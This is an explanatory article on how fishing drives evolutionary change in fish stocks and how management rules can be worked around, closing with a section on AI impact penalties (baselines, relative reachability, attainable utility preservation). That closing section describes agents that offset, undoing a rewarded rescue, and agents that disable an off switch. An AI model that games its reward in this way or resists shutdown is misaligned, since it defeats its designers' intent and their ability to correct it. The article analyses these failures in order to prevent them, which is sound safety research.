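The zebrafish had longer to recover. In *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations*, van Dijk, Sadler and colleagues (2024) compared the lines after ten generations without harvest. Fish from lines that had lost their largest members were now as long as fish from lines that had lost their smallest, and they laid more eggs. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that such changes are reversible if the recovery period is long enough.

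That conclusion fits the comparison between those two lines better than the comparison with the randomly fished line, whose fish were 1.5 mm (6.4 percent) longer than either. Van Dijk and colleagues put the earlier gap at 4.9 mm, which would mean most of it had closed. Based on the maximum lengths from 2015, it was only 1.8 mm and had changed little. Leftover downsizing also can't explain why the line that researchers had once selected for large size was short too. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the randomly fished line may have kept more variation for selection to act on, or may grow better because its fish are less aggressive.

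### How researchers tell evolution from plasticity

In the wild, the average length of a fished stock can fall because few fish live long enough to grow large. It can also fall through plasticity, a change in a trait caused by living conditions rather than genes. Hungry fish, for example, may stay small even if they carry genes for fast growth. If hunger is the only cause, better feeding would bring large fish back within a generation.

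The most direct test is to raise fish from different stocks in the same conditions, as the zebrafish team did, but that is difficult for large sea fish and impossible for past generations. Biologists therefore often use records of age, length and maturity to estimate a *probabilistic maturation reaction norm*, which gives the chance that a fish of a certain age and size will mature. Suppose half of three-year-olds measuring 40 cm used to mature. If food improves, more fish reach 40 cm by age three and the stock matures younger on average, but a 40 cm three-year-old still has a 50% chance of maturing. If three-year-olds now have a 50% chance at 34 cm, faster growth can't explain the change, and evolution becomes a more likely cause.

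This method assumes that living conditions affect maturity mainly through growth, as Svedäng, Hornborg and Grimvall (2024) point out in *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod (Gadus morhua)*. If warmer water triggered maturity directly, the curve would move without any evolution. Studies of size at maturity have also reached different conclusions. For North Sea cod, researchers judged selection for early-maturing fish the simplest explanation. In Lake Erie, size at maturity changed in several species at the same time, regardless of how heavily people fished them.

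Researchers can also compare DNA in tissue from fish caught decades apart to see whether particular gene variants became more or less common. But migration can also change a stock's genes. Helmerson, Durant and colleagues (2025), in *A century of anthropogenic perturbations impact genomic signatures*, found that Barents Sea cod had interbred with coastal cod to varying degrees over the twentieth century, and more in recent decades. Off Greenland, one genetic group of cod completely replaced another at some spawning grounds, according to *Spatiotemporal SNP analysis reveals pronounced biocomplexity at the northern range margin*. A researcher who compared only the earliest and latest samples from such a place could mistake the arrival of different fish for evolution.

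### The shrinking cod of the eastern Baltic

Cod in the eastern Baltic have little contact with other cod, so migration is a less likely explanation there. Catches peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. Crews then fished the stock at two to three times the sustainable rate, and it collapsed. Targeted fishing has been banned since 2019.

Han, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, studied 154 fish from the Bornholm Basin, the stock's last major spawning ground. Research cruises had caught them between 1996 and 2019 and stored their ear stones, which grow with the fish. The usual method of counting rings doesn't work well for these cod, so the team found each fish's age from seasonal changes in the chemistry of the stone. They then fitted a standard growth curve,

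L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L(t) is size at age t, k is how quickly growth levels off, t₀ adjusts the starting point, and L∞ is the asymptotic length, the size the fish would approach if it lived and grew indefinitely.

The median asymptotic length, at which growth levels off, fell by 48 percent between 1996 and 2019, as measured on the ear stones. Converted to body length, it fell from 1,150 mm to 539 mm. These figures are extrapolations, since the oldest fish in the sample was seven, and none from 2014 or 2019 was older than five. The fish grew as much in their first year as before, but levelled off sooner.

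Han and colleagues looked for links between growth and about 680,000 variable sites in the DNA of 152 fish. No single site passed the usual statistical threshold for so many comparisons, so the team tested the 336 sites with the strongest links to growth as a group. By chance alone, a variant that becomes rarer in one period is equally likely to become rarer or more common in the next. The 336 variants tended to keep changing in the same direction, more strongly than in any of 1,000 random rearrangements of the data. They also overlapped more than expected with the parts of the genome that changed most between 1996 and 2019. Three clusters, on chromosomes 3, 6 and 14, are close to genes that other researchers have linked to growth or maturity in animals such as salmon, chickens and cattle. One version of a large inverted stretch of chromosome 12 also became steadily rarer.

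These results support genetic change, but growth fell over the same years that the samples cover, so a variant that drifted steadily in frequency for unrelated reasons would tend to correlate with growth too. Comparing the 336 sites with random ones doesn't by itself rule this out. Han and colleagues say that definitively linking the variants to fishing is beyond their study's scope. Their institute's press release, GEOMAR's *"Shrinking" Cod* (2025), more confidently describes the findings as confirmation that the shrinking has a genetic basis.

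Svedäng and colleagues favour a different explanation for the same stock. They combined Swedish survey records from 1919 to 1983 with international surveys since 1991 to track the length at which half the cod are mature. It fell from about 60 cm to about 40 cm in the 1930s, held steady until the early 1990s, and has since dropped to about 20 cm. Over the century, this length was greater when the largest fish in the surveys were longer, when each young fish that joined the stock yielded more catch, and when herring, an important food for cod, were more plentiful. They conclude that plasticity plays an essential part and that poorer growth has made cod mature earlier.

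Two of their arguments concern the fishery directly. The first is that trawls mainly catch cod from about 35 cm, while these fish start to mature before they reach 20 cm. But a fishery that kills fish at 35 cm favours those that spawn before they reach that size. The second, stronger argument is that size at maturity kept falling while fishing declined to almost nothing. By the breeder's equation, evolution due to fishing should have slowed or stopped.

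The correlations with growth don't rule out evolution, because they would also appear if the cod had evolved to grow slowly. Han and colleagues have some evidence against purely environmental causes. The Baltic's surface warmed by about 1.5°C during the period they studied, which one theory predicts would shrink fish by only 6 percent. They also expect a lack of oxygen to slow growth at every age, including the first year. A shortage of herring, however, would mostly affect older cod and leave first-year growth unchanged. Cod in the same stock also grew faster between the 1960s and 1980s before their growth declined again, which suggests that conditions in the Baltic can alter growth considerably.

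GEOMAR's 2025 survey found no rebound in body size after six years of the ban. Thorsten Reusch, who supervised the genome study, presents this as a sign that evolutionary change reverses slowly. But six years cover only a few cod generations, and continued poor feeding would also have kept the fish small. Svedäng and colleagues don't rule out evolution. They warn that a rise in deaths from causes other than fishing could itself have favoured early maturity.

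### Genomes from other fished populations

An earlier study by Pinsky and colleagues looked for genetic change in Atlantic cod over time and found no strong effect of fishing. According to *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* (Hooft van Huysduynen, Campuzano Jiménez and colleagues, 2026), Pinsky's team thought the changes in the fish were due to either plasticity or small shifts in many genes.

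Small shifts in the frequency of gene variants are hard to detect. Suppose body length depends on 300 variants, each fish has two copies of each gene, and every copy of a "long" variant adds 0.1 cm. The average fish would become 3 cm shorter if each long variant became rarer by only 5 percentage points, say from 50 to 45 percent. In a sample of 30 fish, chance alone typically moves an estimated frequency by about 6 points. Testing genes one at a time would probably miss the change, which is why Han and colleagues tested their variants as a group. A negative result like that of Pinsky's team is therefore good evidence against large changes in a few genes but weaker evidence against evolution as a whole.

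Atlantic salmon offer a clearer case because one gene, *vgll3*, has a large effect on the age at which they mature. In some stocks, the average age at maturity fell as the late-maturing variant became rarer. *Temporal allele frequency changes in large‐effect loci reveal potential fishing impacts* (Miettinen, Romakkaniemi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a way fishing could cause these changes, using scales from salmon caught in the northern Baltic region between 1928 and 2020. Fish with the late-maturing variant tend to be larger and to return from the sea earlier in the season, so crews that fish early catch more of them. A fishery's opening date can therefore select for a trait even if the gear catches every fish that passes.

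Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues report a far more widespread signal in *Copadichromis mloto*, a small cichlid fish in Malawi. Crews in Lake Malombe have fished it intensely for decades with nets that take fish of all sizes. Males there now breed in their first year, while males in the much larger Lake Malawi breed in their third. The team compared nearly 200 genomes from the two lakes and simulated how much the populations would have diverged without selection. In Lake Malombe, 473 regions of the genome had diverged more than that. Some of the strongest signals lie near genes that affect growth or the timing of reproduction. Genes near the signals were also more than four times as likely as expected to differ in activity between the testes of fish from the two lakes.

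The comparison can't separate the effects of fishing from those of other differences between the lakes. Lake Malombe is shallower, murkier and richer in food, and its bed may have been dry as recently as 200 years ago, so the fish have also had to adapt to a new habitat. The team has no genomes from before the heavy fishing, so it can't tell which genetic changes came later. They argue that the early breeding appeared just as fishing intensified, and that murky water explains changes in genes for vision better than changes in genes for growth. The differences in gene activity are less informative, because living in different lakes would probably cause some of them even without genetic change. If fishing did cause the early breeding, it did so mainly by shortening lives, as in the example of the early and late types, rather than by selectively removing the largest fish.

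### How quickly wild stocks change

Audzijonyte and colleagues converted published results into percentage change per year. The figures below for computer models and wild stocks cover fishing that would remove 39 to 63 percent of a stock each year if nothing else killed the fish. The silverside experiments removed 90 percent.

| Kind of evidence | Mean change per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution in computer models | 0.25% | 0.02% to 0.93% |
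| Trait change in wild stocks | 1.10% | 0.11% to 4.04% |
| Silverside experiments | not given | 1.15% to 17.38% |

A trait that declines by 0.25 percent a year loses about a tenth of its value over 40 years, and one that declines by 1.10 percent a year loses more than a third. Some fisheries scientists cite the lower rates to argue that ordinary overfishing is the more urgent problem, while others cite the higher rates to argue that managers should routinely assess evolutionary effects.

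Models and wild stocks may differ because the models leave something out, or because plasticity accounts for much of the change in the wild. The average for wild stocks is probably also too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a finding of no change and the few rates of zero had to be left out of the analysis.

The Baltic cod's asymptotic length fell by 48 percent in 23 years, or about 2.8 percent a year. That is within the range for wild stocks but three times the fastest rate of evolution in the models. At the models' fastest rate, the cod's asymptotic length would have fallen by about 19 percent over the same period. If the models are roughly right, fishing-induced evolution could explain part of the decline, but poorer conditions or some other cause would have to explain more than half.

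Recovery time in the wild depends on how long a generation lasts. Fifteen generations take 15 years for silversides but many decades for cod. Some wild fish have recovered sooner. Salinas and colleagues cite pike in England's Lake Windermere, whose growth appears to have rebounded when fishing eased. Natural selection seems to favour fast growth in that lake. Where it favours fast growth only weakly, a stock may keep its fishing-era traits long after the fishery has closed. Han and colleagues call this delayed harm "Darwinian debt".

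### When the numbers return but the value doesn't

A manager who counts fish could miss a drop in egg production. Suppose a fishery reduces a population of 1,000 females to 200, and a ban then lets it return to 1,000. If the new females differ from the old ones as the downsized zebrafish differed from the randomly fished line, each lays 3.6 eggs a day instead of 5.4. The population then produces two-thirds as many eggs as it did before fishing, and would need 1,500 females to produce as many as it once did. A manager who tracked total weight would estimate egg production more accurately, because the two lines laid about the same number of eggs per gram.

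The covariance test measures only the immediate loss, so it would not detect the lower egg production in this example. It could also show a large selective loss in a stock whose traits are purely plastic, even though the survivors' young would grow as large as the fish that crews had removed, given food and time. If the traits are heritable, even a modest loss in each generation can accumulate, because each harvest is taken from the offspring of earlier survivors.

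Selective loss can therefore do more lasting damage to things that reproduce than to things people can copy or replace. A deleted file can be restored exactly from a backup, but a fish stock can only regrow from its survivors. If fishing has changed the traits they pass on, protecting them restores the number of fish sooner than it restores their size or egg output.

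## What happened when fisheries limited the damage?

Fishery managers usually limit one quantity, such as the tonnes a crew may land or the length of the fish it may keep. The crew still works for the value of what it lands, and it can change anything the rule doesn't limit. Over several generations, the fish may change too.

### High-grading under a weight quota

A catch quota limits the weight of fish a crew lands, but the crew can catch more and throw some back. *High-grading* means discarding less valuable fish to fill a quota with better ones. It pays when large fish sell for enough extra per kilogram. *Economic repercussions of fisheries-induced evolution* (Eikeset, Richter and colleagues, 2013) models the economics of Northeast Arctic cod, the world's largest stock of Atlantic cod. It lists Norwegian minimum prices, which rise from 9.25 kroner per kilogram for cod under 1 kg to 17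 kroner for cod over 6.5 kg. Eikeset and colleagues found little evidence that trawlers earn such a premium for large cod, but thought it might matter for smaller coastal boats.

Suppose a coastal crew has a quota of 100 tonnes, and its catch by weight is half cod under 1 kg and half cod over 6.5 kg. If the crew keeps everything, it hauls 100 tonnes and earns about 1.31 million kroner. If it throws back the small cod, it has to haul 200 tonnes to fill the quota but earns 1.7 million. This practice, called high-grading, pays as long as the second 100 tonnes cost less than about 390,000 kroner to catch.

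If all the discarded cod die, the crew lands exactly its quota but kills twice as many fish of both sizes as before. It now lands only large cod, but it still kills large and small cod in the same proportion. High-grading shifts the deaths toward large cod only if some of the discarded fish survive.

Iceland bans discarding. In *High-Grading in a Quota-Regulated Fishery*, Kristofferson and Rickertsen (2005) found small amounts of high-grading of Icelandic cod on both longline and net vessels between September 1998 and June 2001, and concluded that the ban was effective. Discards were also low in Norway, where *Estimation of discard of cod* puts those by gillnet boats under 15 metres at no more than 0.73 percent of the cod catch by weight, with occasional signs that crews threw back smaller cod they could legally have landed.

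Later evidence from Iceland is less reassuring. FiskerForum reports that an official study estimated discards at around 3 to 5 percent. In 2018, however, the country's audit office found the monitoring poor and irregular. In March 2022 the fisheries directorate flew drones over boats fishing for lumpfish. *Extensive Discarding Observed With Use of Drones* (Hafstað, 2022) reports that every boat the directorate monitored was discarding fish, including large spawning cod.

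A high-grading crew would normally keep large cod, so the lumpfish crews probably had another motive. They may have had no quota for cod, which would give them a reason to throw back even the best fish. Lack of quota accounted for the greatest quantity of discards in the samples from Shetland crews described in the Scottish Government's *Collection of Data to Inform the Implementation of a Discards Ban*.

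The European Union phased in a broader rule, the landing obligation, between 2015 and 2019. Crews must keep certain catches, record them and count them against their quotas. A study for the European Commission found isolated successes but little widespread change in crews' behaviour, according to CINEA, an EU executive agency. WeAreAquaculture's *EU's landing obligation to reduce bycatch has not reached full potential* lists several causes, including weak incentives to comply, ineffective monitoring, and the loss of valuable catch when crews switch to more selective gear. The Brussels Times' *EU fisheries policy falls short as fish stock recovery lags* (2026) reports that the Commission's own evaluation found that discarding continues. Inspectors can sometimes infer discarding from what crews land, and Holah et al. mention landings with no small fish at all as one indicator.

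A landing obligation that worked perfectly would stop the crew in the example from killing 200 tonnes of cod to land 100. But small cod would then use up quota that the crew could fill more profitably with large cod, so the crew would have a stronger reason to fish where large cod gather. It would kill less cod in total, but large cod could make up a larger share of what it killed.

### Minimum sizes and harvest slots

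According to IGB, a German freshwater research institute, minimum size limits allow people to catch the largest fish, partly on the assumption that growth slows with age. Crews fishing for eastern Baltic cod could keep only fish of 35 cm or longer, according to Mongabay, but the stock still lost its large fish before the 2019 ban. A *harvest slot* adds a maximum length, so people must release both small and very large fish.

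In *Saving large fish through harvest slots outperforms the classical minimum-length limit* (2020), Ahrens, Allen and colleagues compared the two rules in a model of northern pike, a predatory fish that grows to about a metre. In their main simulations, people took about 40 percent of the fish open to harvest each year. The team searched for the length limits that maximized the weight landed, the number of fish landed, the number caught (including those released) and the number of trophy fish caught.

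A minimum limit alone usually gave the greatest weight, but adding a maximum cost little. When the fishing rate matched the natural death rate of adults, a slot with a minimum of 25 to 40 cm and a maximum above 80 cm still gave at least 95 percent of the greatest possible weight. Slots were better than minimum limits for the number of fish landed unless fishing was light. They were also best for a combined objective,

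ln(weight landed) + ln(fish caught) + ln(trophy fish caught).

The logarithms prevent an optimizer from sacrificing one term completely. Halving the trophy catch lowers the score by 0.69, and the optimizer can offset that only by doubling one of the other two terms or raising both by an equivalent amount. As the trophy catch approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. The restaurant agent in Cross and colleagues' example could give up customer satisfaction entirely because its objective lacked this property.

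This protection is expensive for a crew paid by weight. Under the most common assumption about how breeding depends on stock size, the compromise slot gave only about 55 percent of the maximum catch by weight. But fish of different ages contributed fairly evenly to egg production, much as they would without harvesting. Under the minimum size limit that maximized weight, young fish laid most of the eggs.

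The extra eggs that large females lay per kilogram made little difference to which limits worked best, unless egg number rose with roughly the square of body weight. Ahrens and colleagues explain that young fish survive better when there are fewer of them. With their standard settings, and equal survival for all mothers' eggs, the number of young fish that join the stock, as a share of the unfished number, is

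6.1e / (1 + 5.1e),

where e is egg output as a share of its unfished level. Halving egg output therefore costs the stock only 14 percent of its young fish, but cutting it to a tenth costs 60 percent. A fishery can cause a large selective loss of eggs and a much smaller loss of young fish, as long as the stock isn't already badly depleted.

Ahrens and colleagues left out some other ways large fish may matter, such as spawning at different times and leading migrations. They also didn't model how people would respond to the rules. Their results show that protecting large fish needn't reduce the weight of the catch much but, given these omissions, probably understate the value of that protection.

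A slot also works only if fish survive being released. The model uses a death rate of 7.8 percent for released pike, an average from studies of angling. At that rate, a large pike has a 67 percent chance of surviving five releases, compared with 17 percent if 30 percent died each time. A fish also has to grow through the slot before the maximum length protects it. If people take 40 percent of the fish in the slot each year, about 22 percent escape harvest for three years, but only 8 percent for five.

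Tiainen, Olin and colleagues (2017), in *The capability of harvestable slot-length limit regulation*, tested both rules in four small forest lakes in Finland. Some lakes had only a minimum limit of 40 cm, and the others had a harvestable slot of 40 to 64.9 cm. Pike of 65 cm or more disappeared from the minimum-limit lakes within four years but remained in the slot lakes. Four lakes are a small sample, but the result matches what the rules should produce. Tiainen and colleagues caution that large pike may still decline under a slot where growth is slow and fishing is intensive, as the calculation above also suggests.

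Results on the Swedish coast were less encouraging. In 2011, managers there introduced a slot of 40 to 75 cm and a limit of three pike per person per day. Berggren, Bergström and colleagues nevertheless found that large pike had declined over roughly two decades to 2018, in *Warmer water increases early body growth of northern pike (Esox lucius)* (2021). Much of that period came before the slot, and seals and cormorants, which eat pike, had become far more numerous. Slow-growing fish also dominated the older age groups in an area closed to fishing, so fishing can't be the only cause.

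The maximum length also matters. *Eco‐evolutionary responses to recreational fishing under different harvest regulations* reports that slots helped less than expected in a computer model of trout. One explanation it gives is that even the strictest slots protected only 20 to 30 percent of the largest trout.

### What a target for spawning biomass can miss

Many managers judge a stock by its spawning biomass, the total weight of its mature fish. A stock could meet a target of 1,000 tonnes of mature females with 250,000 females of 2 kg and 50,000 of 10 kg, or with 500,000 females of 2 kg. The second stock would have no large females and would lay about 14 percent fewer eggs, based on the average relationship between weight and egg number that Barneche and colleagues found. A manager who looked only at total weight would miss both differences.

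Evolution can make the figure more misleading. If fish begin to mature two years earlier, managers count them as spawners two years earlier, even though the stock contains no more fish. In the model of Northeast Arctic cod, evolution raised the mature share of the stock's biomass, which Eikeset and colleagues warn could mask a fall in total biomass. When they simulated fishing at historical rates, the evolving stock had slightly more spawning biomass than the one that couldn't evolve, but less biomass overall.

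Forecasts can also be too optimistic if they leave out differences between mothers. Arlinghaus et al. (2010) found that a pike model that omitted mothers' effect on their offspring's early survival could overestimate the spawning stock by up to 17 percent and the harvest by up to 11 percent.

One alternative is to track total egg production, which fisheries scientists generally consider a better measure of a stock's capacity to reproduce than spawning biomass, according to *Global patterns and drivers of fish reproductive potential on coral reefs* (Hadj-Hammou, Cinner and colleagues, 2024). Tracking eggs would reveal the 14 percent fall in the example. But about 84,000 more small females would restore the total, so a manager could also meet an egg target without keeping any old fish.

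To protect the mix of ages, managers therefore need to count old fish specifically. Kopf and colleagues want fisheries agencies to recognise and prevent "longevity overfishing". The University of Exeter's *Study shows why elderly animals offer crucial scientific insights* explains that managers don't currently treat the loss of old fish as a type of overfishing. A manager could, for instance, set a minimum number of fish above a certain age, alongside the target for total weight.

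### Marine reserves

Slots and age targets require managers to decide which fish to protect. A reserve that bans fishing avoids this decision by protecting every fish inside it from legal fishing, whether the fish is valuable for its eggs, its age or its knowledge of a migration route.

Hadj-Hammou and colleagues compared 1,633 coral reef sites, adjusting for differences in habitat, depth and human pressure. They estimated that fully protected sites had 2.37 times as much fish over 20 cm long, by weight, as fished sites, and 2.05 times the egg output. For the family that includes groupers, which are important to reef fisheries, egg output was 5.46 times as high (95 percent interval 2.53 to 11.9). Snappers showed no clear benefit. The team calculated egg output from the species and sizes of the fish at each site, and didn't measure how many young survived. The protected sites may also have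 differed from the fished sites before protection began.

The gain in eggs was smaller than the gain in the weight of fish over 20 cm. This surprised the researchers, because large females lay more eggs per kilogram. They attribute the difference to the mix of species and sizes. A reserve protects every fish inside it, and many of the heavy ones can be immature or belong to species that lay few eggs.

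Protected areas leave crews with less fishing ground. Landings may fall, especially if few larvae drift out to places where people fish, and crews may fish harder elsewhere. Hadj-Hammou and colleagues estimate that fully protecting 30 percent of sites would raise egg output by 24 to 33 percent, depending on the region, but they assume no fishing moves to the remaining sites.

Suppose crews take 20 percent of a stock each year, the fish stay where they are, and managers close 30 percent of the area. If all the fishing effort moves to the open 70 percent, crews take about 27 percent of the fish there, or 19 percent of the whole stock, in the first year. Yet the share of fish that would escape fishing for ten years rises from 11 percent to 33 percent, almost all of them in the reserve. The reserve would therefore let many more fish grow old, even though it barely reduces the number killed at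 first. It would do much less for a stock like Norwegian herring, which migrates hundreds of kilometres.

### Whether it pays to prevent evolution

Eikeset and colleagues calibrated their cod model with about 70 years of data and ran it in two versions. Growth, maturity and investment in reproduction could evolve in one version but could change only through plasticity in the other. For each version, they searched for the fishing rule that earned the trawler fleet the most profit between 1932 and 2100, discounting future profits by 2 percent a year.

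| Model and rule | Fishing rate | Average catch (thousand tonnes) | Value (billion US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving stock, best rule | 0.34 | 469 | 25.4 |
| Non-evolving stock, best rule | 0.35 | 443 | 25.3 |
| Evolving stock, rule that ignores evolution | 0.35 | 470 | 25.4 |

A fishing rate of 0.34 removes about 29 percent of the exposed fish in a year if nothing else kills them. The best rule was almost the same with or without evolution, so a manager who ignored evolution would have lost practically nothing. The simulated cod still evolved under the best rule, but they grew faster and matured earlier, which made the stock slightly more productive.

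At the historical average rate of 0.68, evolution slightly reduced profits, but only with the 45 cm minimum size used in the main model. Faster-growing cod reached 45 cm while they were still too young to spawn, and trawlers could then catch them. The loss disappeared when the team lowered the limit to 25 cm or raised it to 85 cm, although profits at 25 cm were lower overall.

These results depend on cod evolving to grow faster. Silversides evolved slower growth when researchers removed the largest fish, and Han and colleagues suspect that Baltic cod did the same. A later model of Northeast Arctic cod by Zimmermann and Jørgensen gave mixed economic results and called earlier studies into question, according to the University of Bergen's *What are the bioeconomic consequences of fishing-induced evolution?*

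In *The Economics of reversing fisheries-induced evolution* (2023), Schenk, Zimmermann and Quaas studied the cost of reversing the evolution that has made North Sea cod smaller. The cod matured at an average of 50.6 cm in 2019. Raising that to 53 cm by 2050 would cost about 10 percent of the fishery's economic surplus (Kowatek, *North Sea cod are getting smaller*), because managers would have to reduce harvests. Spreading the recovery over a century would cost much less.

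In a press release on the study (Kietzmann, 2023), the researchers say that good economic management would have largely avoided the undesired changes, and that reversing them now is costly in the short run but pays off in the long run. How much it pays off depends on how much weight people give to future benefits. At the 2 percent discount rate in the Northeast Arctic model, a benefit a hundred years away counts for 14 percent of the same benefit today.

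### The case for simply catching less

In the model, the best fishing rate for Northeast Arctic cod was half the historical average, with or without evolution. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the modellers, told the Austria-based international research institute IIASA (2013) that crews should take 50 percent less fish at first, and that sustainable yields could then rise more than 30 percent above their level at the time. The team didn't test harvest slots, so the model can't show whether protecting large fish would add to that gain.

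Catching less also protects old fish. At a fishing rate of 0.68, about one exposed fish in 900 escapes the fishery for ten years, compared with one in 30 at a rate of 0.34. An ordinary limit on total catch can therefore multiply the number of old fish many times over, provided it limits the fish killed as well as those landed.

If fish haven't evolved, lower catches may be enough to bring back later maturity. Pinsky's team found no strong genetic effect of fishing in two cod populations and thinks these fish could mature later again if their environment changed, according to Rutgers University's *Study suggests reducing fishing and addressing environmental changes would help cod recover*. If the changes are inherited, recovery may be incomplete. *Marine food web perspective to fisheries‐induced evolution* (Hočevar and Kuparinen, 2021) describes simulations of Lake Constance in which fished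 species recovered substantially after fishing stopped, but didn't return to their earlier levels when the trait changes were heritable.

The economic case for ordinary limits is strong for catches and profits, which the cod model measures. It is weaker for the mix of ages and for knowledge of migration routes, because the model gives them no value of their own. Even at the lower fishing rate, fishing would kill 29 of every 30 exposed fish within ten years if nothing else killed them first. A stock that depends on very old fish would need an even lower rate or a reserve.

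| Rule | Quantity limited | Quantity that moved, or could move |
|---|---|---|
| Catch quota by weight | Tonnes landed | Tonnes caught and thrown back |
| Landing obligation | Legal discards | Unrecorded discards |
| Minimum size | Harvest of small fish | Share of the harvest taken from large fish |
| Harvest slot | Harvest of small and very large fish | Harvest of middle-sized fish, and deaths after release |
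| Spawning biomass target | Fall in the weight of mature fish | Age of the spawners |
| Marine reserve | Fishing inside the boundary | Fishing outside it |
| Lower total catch | Fish killed each year | Crews' income while the stock rebuilds |

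## How do AI researchers measure and penalize side effects?

A harvest slot protects large pike because somebody knew that large pike mattered. The designer of a household robot can't foresee everything it might break, so researchers looked for a penalty on change in general. Most of their proposals share a form that Lindner and colleagues use to compare them:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state).

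The baseline is the state that counts as "no impact". The deviation measure, d, is how far the current state is from the baseline. The scale, λ, sets how much task reward the agent gives up per unit of deviation. λ works like the rate of a Pigouvian tax, except that the tax is on deviation rather than on a known harm.

The penalty's scale, λ, also separates intended effects from side effects. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, and saves 0.2 points by walking through a vase instead of around it. If the measure gives a deviation of 0.5 for breaking either the eggs or the vase, any λ between 0.4 and 20 leads the agent to spare the vase and still make the omelette. With a smaller λ it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it doesn't make the omelette. Designers don't know the limits of that range in advance, so *Conservative Agency* (Turner,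 Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests lowering λ until the agent does useful work, which makes them less likely to deploy an agent that is too careless.

### Compared with what?

Fisheries scientists also have to choose a baseline, and the loss of old fish that Barnett and colleagues found depended on which one they used. The choice matters more for an AI agent, because the agent acts on its comparison with the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines three baselines and presents a small test for the bad behaviour each might cause.

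The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. For example, in a sushi restaurant, a dish travels along a conveyor belt and a customer eats it at the end. Eating is irreversible, so the agent is penalized for it unless it takes the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

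The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

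*Stepwise inaction* compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. An agent rewarded for a rescue is penalized for it once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. But the method can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Researchers correct for this by simulating what would happen after the action and after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either case, and comparing the results.

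The correction doesn't always work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, and once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so it has no reason to close the door. Under the inaction baseline it would have a reason, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

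Offsetting is thus sometimes what people want. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing a step toward the task, such as closing a door the agent opened, and undoing the task's intended result, such as breaking a vase the agent was meant to protect. Neither inaction baseline makes that distinction. A designer could allow all offsetting and keep rewarding the agent as long as the vase is safe, but Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end state, that a high enough reward could also outweigh real side effects, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

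Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road and stops acting at any moment, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Impact is also hard to measure because almost any action changes the world a great deal in the long run. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a tied election. They think this shouldn't count as high impact because nobody could have predicted it, so they compare probabilities instead of outcomes. That helps less as agents become better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, a very capable agent could foresee large effects from nearly everything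 it might do. The agent would then do nothing unless λ were tiny, and a tiny λ would penalize serious harm only slightly.

### What counts as a change?

Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal was to describe the world by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be one possible combination of values for all these facts. Their penalty is

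R = max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|,

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. With a single fact, say whether the exchange closes above some level, a shift from 50 to 50.1 percent gives a penalty of 0.001, and a shift to 90 percent gives 0.4. They hope that with millions or billions of facts, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody would need to measure the facts, since the AI only has to estimate the probabilities. But somebody has to choose them, and a fact tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use, would make all activity look like impact.

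Later measures replaced the list of facts with what an agent could still do. Write reach(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the fastest route takes N steps, then reach(x; y) = γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and if there is no route it is 0. Setting γ to 1 counts only whether a route exists. The *unreachability* measure is

d = 1 − reach(current; baseline).

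This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step therefore has no incentive to avoid others.

*Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent has put out of reach, and by how much:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over states y of max(reach(baseline; y) − reach(current; y), 0).

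Here |S| is the number of possible states. The maximum with 0 means that losses count and gains don't.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, replaces states with auxiliary goals. Each goal i is a reward function, and Vᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect under it from a given state. With n goals,

d = (1/n) × Σ over goals i of |Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(current)|.

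This version uses doing nothing for one step as the baseline and divides the total change by the total value the agent could attain if it did nothing. This makes the penalty a proportion, so a given value of λ has roughly the same effect in different environments.

Relative reachability follows from AUP in two steps. The first step is to use one auxiliary goal for each state y, with a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches y and 0 otherwise. The agent's maximum discounted reward is then γᴺ, so Vᵢ equals reach(x; y), and AUP averages the absolute change in reachability over all states. The second step is to count only the decreases in reachability.

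Turner and colleagues penalize increases in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as decreases, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can pursue more goals if it disables the switch, so a penalty on decreases alone would not apply. AUP penalizes the gain because it is a large change. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that AUP can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

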